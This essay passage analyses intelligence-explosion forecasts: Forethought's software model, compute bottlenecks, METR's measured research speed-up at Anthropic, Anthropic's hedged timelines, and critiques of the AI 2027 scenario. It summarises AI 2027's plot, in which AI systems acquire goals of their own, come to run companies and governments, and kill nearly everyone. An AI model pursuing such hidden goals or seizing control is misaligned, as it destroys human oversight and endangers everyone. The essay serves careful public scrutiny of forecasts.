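### Forethought's forecast of speed and size

The parameter r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it starts or how far it can go. Davidson and Houlden start their model when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They run the model many times, each time drawing values for the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they consider plausible, and count how often each result occurs.

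They assume that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. They also assume that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits.

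| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power. In their model only software improves, so matching three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

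The one-year results depend on both the initial jump and r. Davidson and Houlden think progress will probably become more than three times faster at the start, and that r is probably high enough to keep it from slowing down again before three years' worth is complete. Ten years' worth in one year would require room for more than a ten-billionfold improvement in software, and r would have to stay favourable until software was close to its limits. They consider that combination plausible but unlikely, and they don't expect progress to average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a major change in how people build AI.

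At the median values, the acceleration wouldn't last long. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so an r of 1.2 would drop below 1 after software had covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. Doubling the initial jump makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, but there is little evidence for the jump's size. One of the surveys used to estimate it asked only five researchers, whose estimates for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20.

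The forecast applies only after full automation and assumes that nobody pauses to check the systems' safety or legality. Davidson and Houlden call it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advise readers to trust no more than one significant figure. They also hold the number of chips constant, which they say is conservative because companies would probably keep buying more.

They tested some of the simplifications. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models made little difference. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation left the chance of three years' progress in one year at about 60%, but raised the chance of ten years' progress from 17% to 32%. They say their main conclusion still holds, and a 32% chance is still "somewhat unlikely", but the near doubling matters to readers planning for the extreme case.

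The limits of software are even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimated them partly by asking how much more efficiently a human brain could learn with better data and a better design. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

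The forecast gives no date for full automation, so it doesn't give the chance of an explosion by any particular year. Someone who thought full automation without pauses had a 50% chance by 2035 would give about a 30% chance that it both happens by then and leads to three years of progress in one year.

### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas by training models. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow enormously while the number of chips stayed the same. Epoch AI pointed out that its model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and would overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter a great deal. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more ambitious ideas.

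How serious the shortage would be depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write total research effort as

E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is intellectual labour, C is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The number ρ (rho) shows how well one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. As L grows towards infinity, L^ρ shrinks to zero and E approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

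| ρ | Most that unlimited intellectual labour can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or above | No ceiling |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay for Forethought, discusses the case of −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 32 times faster. With any such ceiling, progress must eventually slow down, whatever the value of r, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort can no longer keep up. But a ceiling of 32 would still allow years of progress in a single year before the slowdown, much more than a ceiling of 4 would. The essay quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other.

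Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether computing power and labour can substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model the two were substitutes, which leaves room for an intelligence explosion. They were complements in a second model, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models because useful experiments may have to grow with them, so that the same chips can run fewer and fewer experiments. The data are not enough to determine which model is right.

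Even without a ceiling, fixed computing power weakens the feedback. When ρ is 0, the contribution of intellectual labour depends on its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and a third on people. They would therefore divide all their estimates of r by three, which turns a range of 1.2 to 1.9 into about 0.4 to 0.6. Their alternative method, which used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead of published papers, gave an r of just under 1 before the division and about 0.3 after it.

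Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering their figure from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead, their final estimate would have been about 0.5. The disagreement over this step matters more than the difference between their data and Epoch AI's.

They justify the small correction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading models. Those models have grown as fast as companies' computing power, so researchers have never been able to run many more of these experiments, yet software has still improved. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers expected their progress to slow by only 40% with a tenth of the computing power. But those researchers were imagining having less computing power themselves, which is different from having a million AI systems share the current amount.

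As evidence for the other side, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and test. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI might improve these predictions. They describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

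Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data will add little. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, or checking how often an algorithm that works in a small model also works in a large one. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests. A reader of their article proposed instead studying what stops AI from doing each task and how quickly those obstacles are shrinking.

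### Harder ideas and stubborn tasks

The model already accounts for Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find, through β. So the objection is a reason to expect a low r, but it can't show that r is below 1. Even for chipmaking, Thorstad's own example, Davidson and colleagues cite data suggesting that each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

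The objection is stronger when applied to the future. If AI research comes to resemble the rest of the economy as it matures, r could fall towards 0.3, and the feedback would fade quickly. Davidson and Houlden allow for a gradual decline, but admit that returns could get worse much sooner than they assume, or not until software is close to its limits.

The model doesn't cover tasks that only people can do, because it begins after they have disappeared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so doing some of them very fast can't fully make up for slowness in others. In the paper's model, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that need a person.

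The second effect could remove the bottleneck. In the strictest case, a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to ten times. If each doubling of technology halves that share, the limit rises to 20 times, then 40. If the share stops shrinking at 5%, the limit stays at 20 times however efficient the AI becomes. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so passing its test wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

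Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain difficult. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they will hold back the rest.

Some work also takes time regardless of who does it. The equation behind r has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill call this implausible, since even the best researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. A large training run can take three months or more. Companies could instead keep improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress this would allow.

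### A test that doesn't wait for full automation

Forethought's main forecast begins when AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, economists working with METR, ask whether the feedback could sustain itself sooner, while people still do part of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even if outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, stay constant.

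Their test multiplies the strength of three links:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, allowing for ideas getting harder to find
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, since a weak link elsewhere can keep the product below 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

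They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, roughly three fifths of that threshold. They add that the gain has been growing and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

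The calculation is rough. It relies on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve also range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and choosing the higher figure would more than double the estimated return to research effort.

Even if the product rises above 1, it might stay there only for a while. Suppose training an AI involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process use almost no computing power would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at work that computers can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the work that most of the economy needs.

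Other feedback loops could make up for a weak software loop. Better AI earns its developers more money, which they spend on more chips and data to build better AI. Forethought's software model excludes this loop by holding computing power constant.

AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Both Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues want the companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much is spent on running these systems.

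## Anthropic's dated predictions and the measured speed-up of its research

In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let METR examine some of the internal figures that outside modellers lack. Anthropic had also published forecasts that gave dates for roughly human-level AI, and in late 2025 Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official forecast of this kind. Readers can therefore compare the wording of Anthropic's forecasts with METR's findings.

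### How the wording changed

Amodei's forecasts are about "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on tasks for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Between October 2024 and March 2025, Amodei and Anthropic gave several forecasts of when this system, or something very like it, would arrive.

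| Statement | Wording | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" | Some chance by the end of 2026 |
| Amodei's essay on export controls, January 2025 | "most likely" in 2026–2027 | Either a chance above 50%, or only that no other period is likelier |
| Amodei's statement on the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | "possibly by 2026 or 2027", "almost certainly no later than 2030" | Some chance by 2027, and perhaps 95% by 2030 |
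| Anthropic's submission to the US government, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Some chance by 2027 |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Near certainty by January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | A chance above 50% by about the middle of 2027 |

Only "most likely" and "we expect" present 2027 as more than a possible date for powerful AI. "Possibly" would be true even if the chance were 2%. Someone who gave powerful AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 90% by January 2029 and 95% by the end of 2030 could sincerely have written everything here except those two phrases.

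The statements about 2029 and 2030 are much riskier for the speaker. If 2030 ends without powerful AI, a 95% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But many readers remembered the earlier year, which Amodei had hedged so heavily that a miss could hardly count against him.

Anthropic's blog post attributed its date to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* but dropped his hedge. Redwood Research noticed that he had written only that powerful AI "could" come that early. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the unhedged view.

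Critics took these dates as salesmanship. AI companies compete for money and attention, and predicting a country of geniuses in two years attracts both. It also gives a government a reason to listen to the company's advice. Some sceptics doubted that Anthropic had convincing private evidence, since it would have had every reason to show it. The suspicion is reasonable. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give the forecast alone less weight, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

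### Turning the prediction into a test

Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, then tried to make this one checkable. It inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields
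- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Redwood proposed counting the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This is generous to Anthropic, since "early 2027" would normally end sooner. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was about 6%, although it thought powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

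A test in July 2027 comes too late to help anyone deciding what to do in 2026, so Redwood also worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic's prediction is right. It did this by shortening the timeline in *AI 2027* to fit Anthropic's date.

| Date | What Redwood thought Anthropic's forecast implied |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work as if 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
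| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. It also said in advance that it would raise its estimate from 6% to about 15% if, in June 2026, engineers were already about three times as fast and AI usually succeeded at tasks of several weeks.

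Early evidence put progress slightly behind the path Anthropic had predicted. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. But AI was improving faster than Redwood had expected. Redwood had projected that AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours in May.

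By November the prediction had less than eight months left to come true, and Anthropic had published evidence against it. The company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Replacing them all is nearly the same as Redwood's test for AI research.

In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Redwood judged that the 90% prediction had not come true by the deadline, although the details were complicated. It also thought the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported in autumn 2025 that AI made them only 20–40% faster, even though it was probably already writing most of the company's code.

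### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed-up of Anthropic's research, which outsiders had previously guessed at. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

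*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR did see test results from unreleased models, and these were important. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then carried on at the old pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

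METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they rose afterward.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
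| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval allows for random error, assuming the main method is right. The second row shows how much the estimate varies with the method, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

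METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers couldn't see. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is useful, but "would not be surprised" has no agreed probability, so a reader can't tell whether METR gave values outside the range a 5% chance or a 30% chance.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. Nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, omitted both limits and opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

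METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, the same share gives 1.24 times.

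METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is directly relevant to the dispute about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

### Faster staff and faster progress

A company's researchers can work ten times as fast without making AI progress ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to show how much the two speed-ups might differ. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

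Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power each supply half of AI progress. If computing power grows at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If software supplies two thirds of progress, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software research, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve three times as fast would then take nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast, which requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises the required speed-up to about ten times because months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas.

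The table shows the same calculation in reverse, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that software accounts for half of all progress.

| Speed-up of staff | Speed-up of software research | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her figure of ten, but it is only weak confirmation because she thinks the true number could be substantially higher or lower. If people account for a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the square root becomes a cube root, and a twelvefold speed-up of staff would make AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

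Redwood had made a similar point a year earlier, estimating that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70%. Whether the gains would then lead to further gains depends on the returns to research effort, r, which these calculations don't estimate.

### Why workers' own estimates are doubtful

In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about a fifth faster, but it had made them about a fifth slower. The tools have improved much since then, so AI may no longer slow developers down. But the experiment showed that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect. They notice the code they didn't have to write, but may forget the time they spent correcting it. They also don't know how long the same task would have taken without AI.

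*wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, is about an earlier Anthropic system card, a company's report on its tests of a model. Heavy users had reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. The higher mean suggests that a few people gave very high numbers. One reader disbelieved the figures because of METR's experiment.

Code output can be counted without asking for anyone's opinion, but it is not a measure of how much faster research is going. Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what growth in Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers. If coding used to take half of their time, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double their code output. A larger increase would mean that they were spending less time on other work per piece of code, perhaps because they had started writing code that wasn't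 worth the effort before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this approach.

One software developer said their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often, so its output had risen without a matching rise in what it achieved.

As with surveys of AI researchers, changes in the reported figures may be more trustworthy than the figures themselves. Reports of 20–40% in autumn 2025 and about 12 times a year later are so far apart that exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain the difference, unless Anthropic had greatly changed how it asked. But the reports can't show whether the true figure in late 2026 was 4 times or 12 times.

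### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are. Based partly on a staff survey, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

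METR thought the argument also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A company can therefore reach a correct conclusion while giving readers poor grounds to believe it. Readers also could not have checked much of the argument, because it relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

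The August risk report is a better test of Anthropic's hedging, because METR could compare the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also called a true figure above two "plausible", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

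METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The company's safety policy has a threshold at two, and "less than two" could equally describe 1.1, so readers could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it should have included how close the guess was.

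### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace before such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

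*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering and shows that the company's position changed within a week. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

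On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of research and on "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had observed in existing ones. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers only Mythos 5.2, while the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

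The word "expect" makes the announcement a forecast. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and it gave no probability. So if progress has not doubled by the end of 2027, nobody will be able to show that the company was wrong.

There is good reason for the policy to allow expectations, though, because benchmark scores can show an acceleration only after the research behind the new models is finished. A company that waited for proof could start its precautions too late, so a safety threshold should count a well-supported forecast.

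Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's more cautious position is also possible, since both 1.6 and 2 are well inside METR's 95% interval. But the contrast between "expect" and "observed" could lead readers to think the measured speed-up was still far from 2, when METR's central estimate was 1.9.

### Reading the hedges without the evidence

Anthropic's interests differ from one audience to another. Investors may welcome fast research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan while playing down the danger. In a risk report, a speed-up figure below two is reassuring and postpones any extra precautions. Readers can therefore judge the company's claims better by considering what each audience would like to hear than by assuming that it always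 exaggerates or always plays things down.

Anthropic could have had more than one motive for the threshold announcement. It committed the company to stronger precautions, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. These precautions are somewhat burdensome, which makes the announcement more believable. But Anthropic was also telling prospective shareholders that its research was speeding up. Lawyers have a further reason to mention a risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one that the company left out.

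How much a company's prediction should change a reader's estimate depends on how likely the company would be to make it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2027. If Anthropic would predict it 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the prediction should raise the reader's estimate to only 27%. If an independent evaluator with full access would predict it 80% of the time when it was coming and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the evaluator's prediction should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

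METR is closer to the second case, but it had limited access and is not fully independent. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redactions. METR also relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. However, it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR probably did not set out to reach this finding.

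The speed-up also surprised others, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Many forecasters reconsidered their timelines, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They were partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence they hadn't seen. Seeing it might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure.

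Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a good reason to hide the details of its model training, but a weaker one for leaving every number out of the threshold announcement, because a rival would learn much less from a probability and a date.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence without giving it to competitors. Less drastically, Anthropic could give its forecasts to METR to publish a year later, when they would be of little use to competitors and anyone could compare them with what had happened.

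## AI 2027: the scenario, its reception and its revisions

METR's assessment of Anthropic had a large effect on the group behind *AI 2027*, one of the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 as a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lifland, who wrote much of it with Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, summarised the plot in 2026 in an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast.

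By early 2026 in the story, AI helps people make software progress 1.5 times as fast as they could alone. In early 2027, a model comes close to automating all of OpenBrain's coding, and China steals it. Over the rest of the year, AI systems build better AI systems until they far surpass the best people at every kind of mental work. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the systems have goals of their own, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

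The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI systems gradually come to run companies and governments, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design within a few months and, with some luck, people keep control. The forecasters thought the disastrous ending more likely.

### What they believed when it came out

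Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. By the time it came out, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so 2027 was no longer any author's median. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that the scenario kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change".

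They described the scenario differently in different places:

| Place | Description |
|---|---|
| Introduction on the website | "our best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like |
| First footnote | "something like our mode", with medians "somewhat longer" |
| Launch post | "an 80th percentile fast scenario" |

The LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces the footnote. All three descriptions can be true, because the most likely year in a lopsided distribution can come before the median. But someone who read only the introduction, with its "best guess" under a title containing a year, could easily conclude that the group expected superhuman AI in 2027. The group added a note about modes and medians to the introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

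The scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's median, which preceded the mathematical timelines forecast on the website. Readers could easily assume that the forecast, one of several research supplements, produced the date. Lifland says the timelines supplement mainly explained the group's reasoning, because moving the story by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting. The supplement on computing power, however, directly shaped the plot.

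### Why they told one dated story

Muehlhauser and Salamon had refused to tell detailed stories about the future because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland accepts this but thinks the details are worth including because they give other people something definite to disagree with. For example, the group forced itself to choose specific goals for the story's AI systems, even though it gave that choice only about a 10–20% chance of being right.

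Lifland also points out that a story made entirely of likely events can be unrealistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A writer who always chose the most likely next step would never include one. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises, though adding more would have given critics more unlikely details to attack.

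In its introduction, AI 2027 compares writing the scenario to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. Such games can reveal questions that people had overlooked, even though nobody expects a real war to follow the same course. The group ran about 25 similar exercises while writing it, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

The story drew a lot of attention, with almost a million people visiting the website within a few weeks. Lifland thinks readers find a concrete story more real than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it.

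A story has to happen in a particular year, so it can't show a probability distribution over dates. The group included a second ending partly so that readers wouldn't think it was too sure of disaster. But the two endings differ only in what people do after the vote, so neither shows what would happen if superhuman AI arrived in 2031, Lifland's median. A short companion story set in the 2030s would have shown the uncertainty about dates much better than a footnote.

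### The two original models

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the timelines supplement. They used two models to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers could.

The time horizon model started from METR's measurements. In early 2025, the best AI systems could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people about 15 minutes, and this length was doubling every few months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how quickly it would keep doubling and how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the required task length was a month and a half of human work, while Lifland's was ten years.

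They preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model. It first estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, then added time for each difference between these tidy problems and a real engineer's job, such as handling much larger codebases. Both models also allowed for AI speeding up the research along the way.

The model versions published with the scenario had medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because the models might have left something out or been based on a complete misunderstanding of the problem.

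### Curves that reach infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of these models, focused mainly on the shape of the time horizon curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and to a faster curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction α, infinitely many doublings fit into T/α months. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The starting point makes little difference. The table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years of work, assuming no speed-up of research.

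| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the faster curve, starting with AI that is 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only about eight months. A Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. About half of the model's weight was therefore on a curve that would have predicted a superhuman coder within four years almost regardless of how capable AI was in 2025.

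Lifland reasonably argues that the curve must eventually reach infinity, because an AI that is better than the best people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail. Moving to longer tasks may also require fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. Someone who can manage a hundred-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may mean learning many new skills.

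But this argument doesn't establish when the curve reaches infinity. The date depends on α, which Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed at 10% without giving a range. The time horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if α is 5%, 45 months if it is 10%, and 30 months if it is 15%. A graph caption in *AI 2027* gave α as 15%. Lifland later said the method's two biggest limitations were the shape of the curve and the disagreement over how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs.

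titotal also compared the models with the past. Once the model's allowance for faster research had sped up the curves further, the central version of the faster one didn't match METR's historical measurements. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3–30%.

METR's 11 data points were too few to identify the right curve. titotal fitted two different curves to them, and both matched closely. On one, the time horizon reached infinity by 2030, while on the other it was a few months then.

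The simulation for the benchmarks-and-gaps model never used the supplement's curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead entered their own estimates of when AI would master the benchmark, and these differed considerably from the curve. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from either model, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

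### The corrections and the reply

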